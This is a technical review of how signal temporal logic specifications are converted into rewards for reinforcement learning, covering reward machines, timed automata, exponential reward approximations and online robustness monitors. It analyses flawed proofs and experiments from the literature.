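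The number of states needed to track a deadline depends on the length of the time step. A 15-minute deadline takes 15 waiting states at one step per minute and 900 at one step per second. Overlapping deadlines can require many more. For "after every visit to A, reach B within 5 steps", the machine only needs to track the oldest unmet deadline, because one visit to B meets all of them. But for "be in B exactly 5 steps after every visit to A", it has to record which of the last five samples were in A, which gives up to 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A 30-step delay gives up to about a billion. If observations can arrive at any real-valued time, no finite set of states is enough in general, because any number of visits can fall within the delay.

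### Predicates on the edges

In *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata*, Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues (2023) use discrete time steps and accept the long chains of states that result. A symbolic automaton is a finite-state machine whose edges carry predicates over the environment's state, such as "x ≥ 4 and y ≥ 4", instead of event names. Their automaton for reaching that region within τ steps is a chain of τ waiting states plus an accepting and a rejecting state. According to Balakrishnan and colleagues, symbolic automata can express everything that discrete-time STL can, but users of their method must translate the formula into an automaton themselves.

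With predicates, the training code can measure how far the robot is from satisfying each one, whereas a machine that only receives the event "reached A" gives the agent no feedback until it gets there. Balakrishnan and colleagues define a potential Φ(s, q), which estimates the distance still to travel from environment state s and automaton state q to acceptance. For each route through the automaton, they add the distance to the region on the next edge to the distances between the regions on later edges, and Φ is the smallest total. The agent receives a reward equal to the drop in Φ at every step, plus a fixed reward on acceptance. With the region x ≥ 4, y ≥ 4 and distances measured along the axes, Φ is 8 at (0, 0) and 6 at (1, 1), so moving from the first point to the second gives a reward of 2.

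Without the extra term, the expected total is the acceptance reward multiplied by the probability of acceptance, so maximising one maximises the other. Balakrishnan and colleagues state that the extra term leaves the best policies unchanged. In episodes of finite length this needs a condition that they don't spell out. The drops in Φ add up to its value at the start minus its value at the end, and the value at the end can differ between failures. Suppose the acceptance reward is 10. A policy that succeeds half the time and otherwise ends 10 units away scores 5 − 5 = 0, apart from the constant for the start. A policy that succeeds 40 per cent of the time and otherwise ends 1 unit away scores 4 − 0.6 = 3.4, so the agent prefers the less reliable policy. In a task with a hard deadline the problem is easy to fix, because every failure ends in the rejecting state and the programmer can give that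 state one fixed potential. (The printed definition makes it infinite, so the programmer has to choose a value anyway.)

They tested the method with Q-learning on four grid tasks, with five training runs each and 100 test runs at each evaluation. The baselines were the acceptance reward alone, a 2020 method by Lavaei and colleagues that counts the remaining automaton transitions instead of measuring distance, and the τ-MDP of Aksaray and colleagues.

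- **Reaching a region on a 6×6 grid within 15 steps.** The distance-based reward was the first to reach a satisfaction probability of 1. The τ-MDP came next but was unstable.
- **Patrolling two regions on a 4×4 grid.** The transition-counting method did poorly, and the τ-MDP suffered from the number of histories when the window grew by a few steps.
- **Visiting three corners of a 25×25 grid in order.** Neither the acceptance reward alone nor transition counting learned anything in 50,000 iterations. The distance-based reward found satisfying trajectories relatively quickly.
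- **Choosing between two routes on a 16×16 grid with obstacles.** The distance-based reward clearly beat transition counting, which favours the route with fewer automaton transitions even when walls make it the harder one. The acceptance reward alone also did well.

The distance term's most impressive result is on the third task, but that task has no deadline, so the experiments provide little evidence about long chains of waiting states. They also used plain grids, where straight-line distance is usually a good guide.

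### Adding clocks

A clock can replace the chain. In *About Time*, Roy, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) define timed reward machines, which add clocks to the states, conditions such as "x ≤ 2" to the transitions, and resets that set a clock back to 0. The two-deadline task then needs only four states ("needs A", "needs B", "done" and "failed") and one clock, which resets when the robot reaches A. The engineer writes these machines by hand because there is no translation from a formula.

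The diagram is smaller, but the agent's table may not be, because the agent still needs the clock's value to choose well. With whole-number time, all clock values above M, the largest constant in any condition, behave alike, so each clock has M + 2 distinguishable values. In one of their tasks, combining a taxi simulation with 500 states and a machine with 6 states gives a product with 51,000 states. That figure fits a single clock with M = 15, since 500 × 6 × 17 = 51,000. The agent met only 1,050 of these states in training.

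Real-valued time also means that a best policy may not exist. In one example from Roy and colleagues, the agent must wait for more than 0 and less than 1 time unit, and waiting lowers the return. A delay of 0.1 gives a return of about 11.13, and shorter delays approach 11.3, but a delay of 0 breaks the condition. They therefore aim for policies that come close to the best possible return. They group clock values that satisfy the same conditions and let the agent choose points close to the whole-number corners of each group. For the taxi task, this raises the product to 1,402,500 states, of which the agent encountered 3,148.

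Another experiment tested how much the placement of rewards matters. A taxi had to pick up a passenger after at least 12 time units, reach a green zone within the next 15, and drop the passenger off within 15 more. The agent learned the task reliably when it was rewarded at each stage, but not when it was rewarded only for completing all three. The machines for the two reward schemes had identical conditions and clocks, so keeping the right memory doesn't by itself make a long task learnable.

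### From a full STL formula to a reward machine

Bozkurt and colleagues automate the step that Roy and colleagues leave to the engineer. Their method accepts formulas with any nesting of temporal operators, including "until", and with intervals that have no upper limit. It evaluates formulas only when the agent observes the system, and the time between observations may vary.

First, they translate the formula into an alternating timed automaton with one clock, using an existing construction for metric interval temporal logic. Because the automaton is alternating, it can follow one branch at an "or" and split into copies at an "and". The agent chooses the branch as part of its action, and all the copies must succeed. A copy can start its own clock from 0, so the automaton can track several deadlines at once.

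The reward machine keeps a list of these copies. Each entry holds a clock value and a share of probability for each automaton location, and the shares across the list add to 1. An "and" divides a share equally between its branches. The machine treats every predicate as if the agent observed it with noise, so a position near a boundary counts as partly inside and partly outside. The reward at each step is a constant r times the total share in accepting locations.

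Their worked example is the requirement that, from some time on, whenever a position leaves the region from 3 to 5 it returns within 1 time unit. With r = 0.1, four observations give the following:

| Observed position | Committed, no violation | Must return before its clock passes 1 | Returned in time | Failed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
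| 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 3.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

At the first observation, the agent commits to keeping the requirement from then on. The position 3.1 is just inside the region, so it counts as 0.6 inside and 0.4 outside. Of the outside part, 0.2 stays committed and 0.2 starts a new clock. At 5.0, which is on the boundary, everything divides in half again. By the fourth observation, the first of these clocks has reached 1.2, so the 0.1 that still depends on it fails permanently.

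The position was never outside the region after the first observation, yet the agent permanently loses a tenth of its future reward. This loss encourages the agent to keep away from boundaries, as Bozkurt and colleagues intend, but it also means that a trajectory can satisfy the formula and still earn less than the maximum. They therefore guarantee only that a policy with the maximum expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1.

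A return below 1 is hard to interpret. If a formula joins two requirements with "and", a policy that always meets one and never the other earns about 0.5 without ever satisfying the formula, while a policy that meets both in 40 per cent of its runs and neither in the rest earns about 0.4. The equal splitting also means that each observation clearly outside the region halves the committed share. After ten such observations the share is 1/1,024, so missing a deadline that starts later reduces the agent's reward by less than a thousandth.

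The formula fixes the number of automaton locations, but the list can grow without limit because each new deadline may need its own entry. Bozkurt and colleagues think this is hard to avoid with real-valued times. They cap the list at N entries (50 in the experiments) and count anything beyond that as failure. With the example's five locations, a full list of 50 entries contains 300 numbers.

The experiments used five simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to moving a robotic hand, and applied the same formula to one horizontal position x in each. The agent had to reach x > 3, then x < −3, and stay between −6 and 6 throughout. A harder version also required it to return to the region between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of every visit to either target. (The printed predicates for that region require x ≥ 2 and x ≤ −2 at once, so an implementation needs the signs swapped.) Every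 agent trained for 400,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for neural-network policies, with five random seeds. The baselines received the last 5, 50 or 500 values of x, or used a recurrent network, and their reward was the formula's robustness up to the current step.

On the easier formula, the reward machine quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1 and beat the baselines on every task except Fetch, a robot-arm task where the baselines were competitive. On the harder formula, the baselines got much worse while the reward machine stayed at or near the optimum. A variant without the simulated noise satisfied the formula about as often but with smaller margins. Bozkurt and colleagues give these results only as smoothed curves, so exact rates can't be compared.

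The gap on the harder formula looks real, but its cause is unclear. The baselines differed from the reward machine in both memory and reward, and no agent combined the machine's reward with a plain history, or its memory with a robustness reward. An ordinary reward machine would also have been a natural baseline, since the harder task needs only 94 states when time is counted in whole steps. These are three stages of the sequence times 31 values for the oldest unmet deadline (none, or 1 to 30 steps left), plus one failure state. The formula nests temporal operators only two deep, so the experiments don't test the deeper nesting that sets the method apart. They also used a single discount of 0.99 instead of the two that the theory prescribes.

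### Formulas as events

In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) have the engineer draw a small reward machine for the stages of the task and use STL formulas as the events that trigger its transitions. They don't translate the formula into an automaton because, they argue, translation tends to produce large automata in which the original task is hard to recognise. A monitor computes upper and lower bounds on each formula's robustness from the trajectory so far, and a transition fires when a bound crosses a threshold. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues prefer short formulas for events and generally use long ones to evaluate complete episodes. In a driving simulation, for instance, "too close to a car in front for 10 steps" is an event, while "eventually spends 15 steps in the right lane", with a horizon of 100, is an evaluation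 formula.

The drawback is that the machine's state no longer contains all the relevant history, because whether the "too close" event fires at the next step depends on the preceding samples. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues suggest adding the formula's current robustness to the agent's observation. That helps, but a single robustness value doesn't determine the next one, so the reward can still depend on history that the agent can't see.

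Their first case study is a grid world in which the agent must pick up a key and open a door. They compared plain PPO with an agent that had a three-state machine, training each five times on each grid size from 6×6 to 12×12. Both had a mean reward of 0.97 on the 7×7 grid, but on the 12×12 grid the mean was 0.98 with the machine and 0.20 without it. The reported means and standard deviations fit runs that either succeed or score exactly 0, which implies that plain PPO succeeded in 1, 5, 4, 4, 4, 2 and 1 of its five runs as the grid grew, and the agent with the machine succeeded in all 35. This is strong evidence that a reward machine helps with a two-stage task, but not that STL does, because "has the key" and "has opened the door" would work equally well as ordinary events.

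STL plays a larger part in the cart-pole study. The cart must move left to region A, then right to region B, and stay there with the pole upright. It earns 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching A, and 10 while in B. Some agents settled for staying near A. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues therefore added a second machine, which uses a long formula as an event and ends the episode when it becomes true:

F[100,200] G[0,300] (x < 0)

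The formula describes a cart that stays on the left for 300 steps, starting somewhere between steps 100 and 200. Some of the ten training runs stalled at a total reward of about 800 without the formula, while all ten reached about 3,000 with it. The size of the effect is surprising because the formula can't become true before step 400 of a 500-step episode. An agent that stays near A therefore loses at most 200 points, at 2 points per step, and it could already earn far more by moving to B.

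## Turning satisfaction of a whole trajectory into rewards at each step

An agent whose state includes a stored window or a set of flags can score the inner formula at every step. The outer formula takes the maximum or minimum of those scores, but Q-learning adds rewards. Either the algorithm has to change, or a sum has to replace the maximum or minimum.

### Two objectives

*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) compared satisfaction probability and expected robustness as objectives.

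The choice between maximizing satisfaction probability and maximizing expected robustness matters most when no policy can satisfy the formula. Suppose a robot has eight steps to reach a region ten steps away. Every policy has satisfaction probability 0, so all policies score equally on the probability objective. Expected robustness is still highest for the policy that gets closest to the region.

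Jones and colleagues also give conditions under which a policy that maximises expected robustness maximises the probability of satisfying φ. When the outermost operator is F, they assume that each sequence of cells either always satisfies φ or never does, that robustness is bounded, and that robustness tends to rise as the agent gets closer to the satisfying set or deeper inside it. In their proof, they essentially write expected robustness as pa − (1 − p)b, where p is the satisfaction probability, a is the average margin of successful runs and b is the average shortfall of failed runs. This rises with p if a and b stay fixed.

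But a change of policy usually changes a and b as well. Of the two policies compared earlier, the first has robustness 0.1 in every run, and the second has 2 in 40 per cent of runs and −0.5 in the rest. Both fit the assumptions if cells at the edge of the region have margin 0.1, a cell deep inside has margin 2 and all cells outside have −0.5. The first policy's action takes the robot to an edge cell it can't leave. The second policy's action takes it through a different edge cell to the deep cell in 40 per cent of runs, and otherwise traps it outside. The second policy still has the higher expected robustness, so the two objectives can disagree even under these conditions.

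### Updating with a maximum

The 2015 paper by Jones and colleagues kept the maximum and changed the algorithm to one they call batch Q-learning. For an outer F, the target for a table entry is the larger of the current window's score and the best entry in the next state, whereas ordinary Q-learning would add them. Each entry also depends on the number of steps left, and the program updates the table only after an episode is complete, working backwards from the end.

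The rule is correct for the satisfaction probability without discounting. The target is 1 if the current window satisfies φ, whatever happens later, and otherwise it is the probability of satisfying φ later.

For robustness, the update rule can lead to the wrong action. Suppose the current window has margin 1. A safe route leads to a window with margin 1.5. A risky route passes through a window with margin −1 and then reaches one with margin 3 or −1, with equal probability. The best margin on the risky route is 3 or 1, because the current window still counts, so the average is 2 and the risky route is better. But the update rule averages 3 and −1 first, which gives the intermediate state a value of 1, and then takes the larger of that and the current margin. The risky route gets a value of 1, so the robot takes the safe one.

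*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) distinguishes the expected value of the maximum reward from the maximum of the expected rewards. The first requires the learner to update a probability distribution over the maximum, while the second needs only a single expected value per state. *To the Max* (2024) also reports a serious theoretical drawback in an earlier learning rule based on the maximum reward.

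Learning with a maximum can, however, be faster than learning with a sum. In a small test problem in *To the Max*, the program randomly skipped some transitions into the best state. When it skipped many, learning with a maximum found the optimal policy significantly faster. The target in a state with the maximum reward is that reward, so it stays fixed while other values in the table are still changing.

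### The log-sum-exp reward

A year later, Aksaray and colleagues kept ordinary Q-learning and approximated the maximum instead. For n numbers x₁ to xₙ and a constant β > 0, they used the log-sum-exp function:

max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ (1/β) log(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ))

The sum of the exponentials is at least as large as its largest term and at most n times that term. Taking logarithms and dividing by β shows that the approximation exceeds the maximum by between 0 and (1/β) log n. For the margins −4, −2, 1 and −1 from the earlier example, the maximum is 1. With β = 1 the approximation gives about 1.18, and with β = 50 it gives 1 to many decimal places. The minimum works the same way with the signs reversed.

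The approximation contains a sum with one term per window, but the sum sits inside a logarithm. Aksaray and colleagues dropped the logarithm and the factor 1/β, on the grounds that neither changes which policy is best. Each remaining term can then serve as the reward for one step:

| Outer formula | Reward for satisfaction probability | Reward for expected robustness |
|---|---|---|
| F[0,T] φ | e^β if the window satisfies φ, 1 if not | e^(βρ) |
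| G[0,T] φ | −e^(−β) if the window satisfies φ, −1 if not | −e^(−βρ) |

Here ρ is the robustness of φ on the current window. Aksaray and colleagues used β = 50, so a satisfying window under an outer F earns e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹. They warn that a larger β shrinks the approximation error but slows learning.

Their main theorem bounds the error introduced by the approximation. A policy that maximises the expected sum of these rewards should have a satisfaction probability, or an expected robustness, within (1/β) log n of the best possible, where n is the number of windows. The patrolling task has 13 windows, so with β = 50 the shortfall should be at most 0.051.

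### A logarithm inside an expectation

The theorem is false, and the error is in the step that drops the logarithm. Taking logarithms preserves the order of numbers but can reverse the order of averages. For example, an even chance of 10 or 1 has a higher average than a certain payment of 4 (5.5 against 4) but a lower average logarithm (1.15 against 1.39). Aksaray and colleagues needed the policy with the best average logarithm, but maximizing their rewards gives the policy with the best average.

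There appears to be no published correction, and the counterexamples below are new calculations rather than results from the literature. Take F[0,9] φ, where φ is being in a region, so that τ = 1 and there are ten windows, one for each time from 0 to 9. The robot starts outside and has two options:

- **Option A** takes the robot into the region for exactly one step, with certainty.
- **Option B** either puts the robot in the region for steps 1 to 9 or keeps it outside for good, each with probability one half.

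With β = 50, the rewards under option A add up to e^50 + 9. Under option B they add up to either 9e^50 + 1 or 10, with equal probability, so the expected sum is 4.5e^50 + 5.5. An agent that maximises the expected sum chooses B, which satisfies the specification with probability 0.5. Option A satisfies it with probability 1, so according to the theorem the chosen option should satisfy it with probability at least 1 − (log 10)/50 ≈ 0.954. If the logarithm were kept, A would score 1.00 and B about 0.55, and the agent would choose A.

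The problem remains if the robot can stay in the region for any number of steps, without Option A's artificial requirement that it leave after one. Suppose a slow route always reaches the region at step 7, while a fast route reaches it at step 1 in half of the runs and never in the other half. The slow route gives three satisfying windows and the fast route gives 4.5 on average, so the sum favours the fast route.

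For an outer G, a violated window gives a reward of −1 and a satisfied one gives almost 0. With ten windows, a policy that violates exactly one in every run has an expected sum of about −1, while a policy that violates nine in 20 per cent of runs and none in the rest has an expected sum of about −1.8. Maximizing the expected sum therefore selects the first policy, which never satisfies the formula, over the second, which satisfies it 80 per cent of the time.

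Venkataraman and colleagues repeated the step and the bound in 2020. They claim in their proof that for an outer F, the expected sum of exponentials exceeds the satisfaction probability by at most (1/β) log n. But if the robot never satisfies any of ten windows, the sum exceeds that probability by 10, while the claimed limit is 0.046. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* adapts the reward to formulas that must hold even after a small delay, and claims that the best policy converges to the right one as β goes to infinity. Ikemoto and Ushio train neural networks with the same exponential form, based on whether each window satisfies φ.

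### What the sum measures

Raising β can't fix the probability reward. When a window's score I is either 0 or 1,

e^(βI) = 1 + (e^β − 1) I

so every step earns a constant 1, plus a fixed bonus if the window satisfies φ. All episodes have the same length, so the constants add up to the same total for every policy. What remains is proportional to the number of satisfying windows. The reward for an outer G has the same structure, since −e^(−βI) = −1 + (1 − e^(−β)) I.

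An ideal learner would therefore find the same policy for every positive β. It would also find the same policy for F[0,T] φ ("visit the charger at least once") as for G[0,T] φ ("stay at the charger the whole time"), because with these rewards the agent maximises the expected number of windows that satisfy φ in both cases.

Counting windows gives a much weaker guarantee than the theorem. For an outer F, the satisfaction probability is at least the best possible value divided by n. For an outer G, the violation rate is at most n times the lowest possible rate. Suppose the best patrolling policy violates the formula in 2 per cent of runs. It then violates at most 13 × 0.02 = 0.26 windows per run on average. The policy that minimises the number of violated windows averages no more than that, so it violates the formula in at most 26 per cent of runs. If some policy always satisfies a G formula,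 minimising the count therefore gives a policy that does too. The same is not true of F formulas, as option B shows.

The robustness reward has a different fault, because the exponential exaggerates extreme outcomes. On the patrolling grid, a window's robustness can only be 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 or −2.5. With β = 50, the penalty is about 7 × 10¹⁰ for a window at −0.5 and about 4 × 10³² for a window at −1.5. A policy that patrols perfectly except in one run in a million, when a single window falls to −1.5, has an expected penalty of about 4 × 10²⁶. If the robot could stand still in A without ever drifting, all 13 windows would be at −0.5, for a total penalty of about 9 × 10¹¹. Standing still would therefore have the higher expected sum of rewards, even though it always violates the formula and has an expected robustness of −0.5, against almost 0.5 for the patrol.

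An agent that trains for 2,000 episodes will probably never see a one-in-a-million failure, so it may learn to patrol anyway. The preference is still strange for a designer who asked for expected robustness. With an outer F, the preference reverses, and a tiny chance of a very large margin can outweigh a guaranteed modest margin.

Exponential objectives are appropriate when the designer wants the agent to be sensitive to risk. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) connects them to a min-max problem whose solutions are robust to changes in the environment. But a designer with that goal would choose β according to how cautious the agent should be, and would be unlikely to make it as large as possible to reduce an approximation error.

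### Repairs

The simplest fix for an outer F is to give a reward of 1 when a window first satisfies φ and end the episode there. The total reward is then 1 for a satisfying trajectory and 0 for any other, so its expected value is the satisfaction probability, which is 1 for option A and 0.5 for option B. For an outer G, the episode ends with a reward of −1 at the first window that violates φ. The update at the last step must not add the value of a next state to the reward.

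Discounting can bring a version of the problem back. With γ = 0.99, a success at step 100 counts for only 0.37, so the agent would prefer a 40 per cent chance of success at step 1 to certain success at step 100. A bounded formula doesn't need discounting, because the episode has a fixed maximum length. The agent's state should still include the time remaining.

If the episode has to continue, the agent can use the final flag of Kalagarla and colleagues, who give a reward of 1 at the last step if the flag shows that the formula holds. They describe earlier methods as maximising a log-sum-exp approximation of the satisfaction probability, and point out that this formulation can't express a required minimum probability. They don't mention the error in the proof.

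These repairs make learning harder because they give the agent less feedback. On the patrolling task, an episode with one violated window scores −1, the same as an episode with 13, so the agent gets no sign of progress until it happens to complete a satisfying patrol. The flawed reward scores these episodes −1 and −13, which at least lets the agent detect improvement.

Expected robustness also has an exact reward at each step. For an outer F, the agent adds the best margin so far to its state and receives any increase in it as a reward. With margins of −4, −2, 1 and −1, the best margin starts at −4 and the rewards are 2, 3 and 0, which add up to the robustness of 1 when added to the starting value. For an outer G, the agent tracks the worst margin so far and receives a negative reward whenever it falls. On the patrolling grid, the extra variable has four possible values, so the table becomes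 at most four times as large. With continuous margins, the agent needs either rounding or a neural network.

A method that scores whole trajectories can keep the logarithm. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017) does this to make robustness differentiable, and its approximation error approaches zero as β grows. Tabular Q-learning can't use that score directly because it needs a reward that can be divided among steps.

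### Partial credit in the experiments

Three papers compare a probability objective with a robustness objective on small grids or partitioned maps:

| Year | Task | Training episodes | Satisfaction, probability objective | Satisfaction, robustness objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | reach a region, then stay out of it | 300 | 1 | 1 |
| 2015 | visit two kinds of region repeatedly | 1,200 | 0 | 1 |
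| 2016 | reach a region | 1,700 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 2016 | patrol two regions | 2,000 | 0.732 | 0.936 |
| 2023 | reach a region and stay, with tolerance for delay | 10,000 | 0.967 | 0.957 |
| 2023 | patrol two regions, with tolerance for delay | 10,000 | 0.648 | 0.657 |

Jones and colleagues obtained the 2015 results using batch Q-learning, and Aksaray and colleagues obtained the 2016 results using the exponential rewards. The 2023 results come from *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*.

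In the 2016 reaching task, a robot must cross a 36-cell grid to a corner region within seven steps. With either reward, the robot almost always reached the region in time, but average robustness was 0.523 with the probability reward and 1.497 with the robustness reward. The cells at the region's inner edge have margin 0.5 and the corner cell has margin 1.5, so the robot went to the corner when trained with the robustness reward and usually stayed at the edge when trained with the probability reward.

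On the patrolling task with the 16-cell grid, Aksaray and colleagues trained one policy for robustness and one for satisfaction probability, each for 2,000 episodes, which took about six minutes. They then generated 500 test trajectories from each policy. The policy trained for robustness satisfied the formula in 93.6 per cent of them, and the one trained for satisfaction probability in only 73.2 per cent. No policy can beat one that truly maximises the satisfaction probability, but training is only guaranteed to find such a policy with infinitely many episodes, as Jones and colleagues pointed out after a similar result in 2015 (0 against 1).

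Their explanation, which the 2016 paper repeats, is that the robustness objective gives partial credit. A robot that almost manages to alternate between A and B has higher robustness than one that wanders, so the objective reinforces the near miss and guides the search. Under the probability objective, both count as failures, so the agent searches more or less at random until it finds a satisfying trajectory.

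This fits the 2015 algorithm well, because a single violated window reduces the score of the whole episode to 0. It fits the 2016 rewards less well, because the probability reward counts violated windows, so a robot that satisfies 12 of 13 scores much higher than one that satisfies none. But this reward gives no partial credit within a window. Missing B by one cell is penalized the same as spending the window in the far corner of the grid, so the reward doesn't show a robot that starts far from the regions which way to go.

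The reported averages support this reading. Every satisfying patrol on this grid has a robustness of exactly 0.5. Average robustness over all 500 trajectories was 0.422 for the robustness-trained policy and 0.084 for the probability-trained one, which implies that their failed runs averaged about −0.72 and −1.05 respectively. If every failure scored either −0.5 or −1.5, about 22 per cent of failures scored −1.5 with the robustness reward and about 55 per cent with the probability reward. So the robustness-trained robot failed less often and stayed closer to its route when it failed.

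The gap between 0.732 and 0.936 is too large to be sampling error, since testing on 500 trajectories gives a standard error of about 0.02 for the lower figure and 0.01 for the higher. But the paper reports only one policy for each reward, and another training run could have produced a different one. The experiment therefore shows only that the robustness reward led to the better patrol in one run on one small grid, with β = 50 and 2,000 episodes. It can't show that the proof's error made the results worse, because both rewards depend on the same mistaken step.

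The fast-shrinking learning rate may have widened the gap, because an agent that must learn nearly everything in about its first hundred episodes benefits most from guidance by near misses. Venkataraman and colleagues' 2020 result of 0.679 is consistent with this, since they used the probability reward with the same learning rate.

In the 2023 study the learning rate fell much more slowly, to about 0.86 after 100 episodes and 0.35 after 1,000. The patrolling results were then 0.648 and 0.657 over 1,000 test trajectories each, a statistically insignificant difference according to the paper. Its learning curves still suggest that robustness can speed up learning on the patrolling task. This is consistent with partial credit, which should help the agent find a good policy sooner without necessarily leading to a better final one. The results are hard to compare directly with those from 2016,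 however, because the 2023 rewards also required tolerance for a one-step delay, and the paper doesn't give the probabilities of its motion noise.

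## Monitor values as rewards and costs

Several methods attach a monitor to the environment instead of changing the agent's state. The monitor keeps its own record of the trajectory and computes a number from it. An offline monitor computes robustness once, at the end of the episode, whereas an online monitor updates its result after every step.

With an offline monitor, the agent receives the robustness as a single reward at the end of the episode. This reward is exact, but the agent gets no feedback before then.

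In an early example, *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016), Li, Vasile and Belta wanted to replace hand-written rewards because a policy that maximises such a reward may still violate the specification. They believed they were the first to use temporal logic in reinforcement learning with continuous states and actions, and they demonstrated their method on tasks that included placing toast. The method computes robustness after the episode ends, according to Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2019) in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*. This suits policy search, which tries whole trajectories and needs only one score for each. *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) also gives its optimiser a score after each run, and the optimiser then picks the parameters for the next one.

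### Conclusions before the horizon

An online monitor can often reach a verdict early. Suppose a signal always lies between 0 and 10, and the monitor is checking F[0,3](s > 4) and G[0,3](s < 4) on the values 0, 2, 5 and 3. The unseen samples could have any margin from −4 to 6 for the first formula and from −6 to 4 for the second. Combining those extremes with the margins already seen gives bounds on the final robustness:

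| Last sample seen | F[0,3](s > 4) | G[0,3](s < 4) |
|---|---|---|
| time 0, value 0 | −4 to 6 | −6 to 4 |
| time 1, value 2 | −2 to 6 | −6 to 2 |
| time 2, value 5 | 1 to 6, satisfied | −6 to −1, violated |
| time 3, value 3 | 1 | −1 |

One good sample is enough to satisfy an "eventually", and one bad sample is enough to violate an "always". The monitor can't establish that an "eventually" has failed or an "always" has held until the end of the time interval. On the patrolling task from the earlier sections, it can report a violation from time 2 onwards but can't confirm success before time 13. If the signal has no known range, the undetermined end of each robustness interval is infinite.

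Gómez Ruiz and colleagues take these bounds from a 2017 monitoring algorithm by Deshmukh and others. They warn that the running robustness of a long formula gives little information about whether the episode will satisfy it, so they prefer short event formulas.

Many reward schemes replace the interval with a single number, the robustness of the trajectory so far, computed as if the episode had just ended. This number is the interval's lower bound for the "eventually" formula in the table and its upper bound for the "always" formula. A positive value halfway through an "always" task therefore means only that the trajectory has not violated the formula yet.

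### Scoring an episode in slices

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh wanted feedback during the episode without having to store histories in the agent's state. Their method applies to formulas of the form G φ or F φ, where the outer operator has no time limit, and it works as follows:

1. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps, and the training code records this slice of the trajectory.
2. For each time t in the slice, the monitor computes the robustness of the inner formula φ at t, using only the samples from t to the end of the slice.
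3. That value becomes the reward for step t, and the learning algorithm updates the policy.

They call these values bounded horizon nominal robustness. Take the formula G F[0,2](s > 4) and a slice with the values 0, 2, 5 and 3. The margins s − 4 are −4, −2, 1 and −1, but the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −1. The first two steps get a reward of 1 because the signal exceeds 4 within two steps, so the steps leading up to a value above 4 are rewarded too. The last step gets −1 only because the slice ends there. The formula allows two more steps, and the next slice might begin with another value above 4.

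The outer operator does not affect the reward, so G φ and F φ give the same reward. The agent maximises the discounted sum of the inner formula's robustness, so large margins at some times can outweigh violations at others.

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh tested the method on two simulated systems, each time against a hand-written reward with the same learning algorithm and settings. One task was to balance a pole on a cart. The hand-written reward was 1 for every step with the pole within 12° of upright and the cart within 2 units of the centre, and −10 otherwise. An agent can collect all of this reward while the cart drifts slowly towards the edge, provided the episode ends first. The STL version required the pole to stay within 2° and the cart within 0.5 units, and the cart's speed to drop below 0.01 again and again:

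G(F(|speed| < 0.01) and |angle| < 2° and |position| < 0.5)

Both agents used double DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, and each slice had 15 steps. From early in training, the agent with the STL reward kept the pole up longer. For this task, the monitor multiplied the scores of the parts joined by "and". This kept scores between 0 and 1, so violations no longer had negative scores.

The other task was to fly a quadrotor to a random goal by controlling its motors directly. The formula required the drone to come within 5 cm of the goal within 5 seconds and to keep its angular velocity within 5° per second. The hand-written reward, taken from earlier quadrotor work, was a weighted sum of distance, tilt, angular velocity and speed. Both agents trained with PPO for a million steps. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh report that the STL agent learned faster and reached a higher normalised reward.

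The quadrotor result doesn't show that the agent learned to meet a deadline. The simulation runs at 200 steps per second, so 5 seconds is 1,000 steps, but the monitor evaluated slices of only 100 steps, or half a second. A drone on course to arrive in three seconds therefore still received a negative reward, which rose as it got closer, much like the distance term in the hand-written reward. The curves also can't show which agent flew better, because each plots that agent's own reward, rescaled. The cart-pole comparison is sounder because it measures both agents by balancing time. Neither experiment's results include how often the trained policies satisfied their formulas.

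### A monitor around an existing environment

*Training Agents to Satisfy Timed and Untimed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hamilton, Robinette and Johnson, 2022) introduced STLGym, a tool that adds a monitor to any environment written for OpenAI's Gym interface. The user lists the variables to record and the formulas to satisfy. After each step, STLGym adds the new values to its record, passes the record to the monitoring program RTAMT, and replaces the environment's reward with the resulting robustness. The learning algorithm needs no changes because the monitored environment has the same interface.

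The fullest account is by Hamilton (2022), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, his dissertation. STLGym has a sparse setting, which gives the robustness of the complete episode at the last step and 0 before that, and a dense setting, which gives the robustness of the trajectory so far at every step. (Hamilton also lists the rewards of Li and colleagues as dense, which conflicts with Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's description.)

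The first of his five case studies compared the dense and sparse settings on a pendulum that had to swing up and stay within 0.5 radians of upright, written F G(|θ| < 0.5). He trained ten agents with each setting and ten with the environment's own reward. The dense agents learned fastest, even when he measured progress by that reward, and the sparse agents failed to learn a good policy.

This is weaker evidence for online monitoring than it looks, because the formula is a special case. In an unfinished episode, every stretch that the "always" could cover ends at the latest sample, so no stretch can score higher than that sample's margin, and the stretch containing only that sample scores exactly that. The dense reward is therefore 0.5 − |θ| at the current step, while the sparse reward depends only on the angle at step 200. So the experiment compared rewarding the angle at every step with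 rewarding it only at the end, and any hand-written angle reward would probably have shown the same difference. A pendulum that was only swinging past upright at step 200 would also satisfy the formula.

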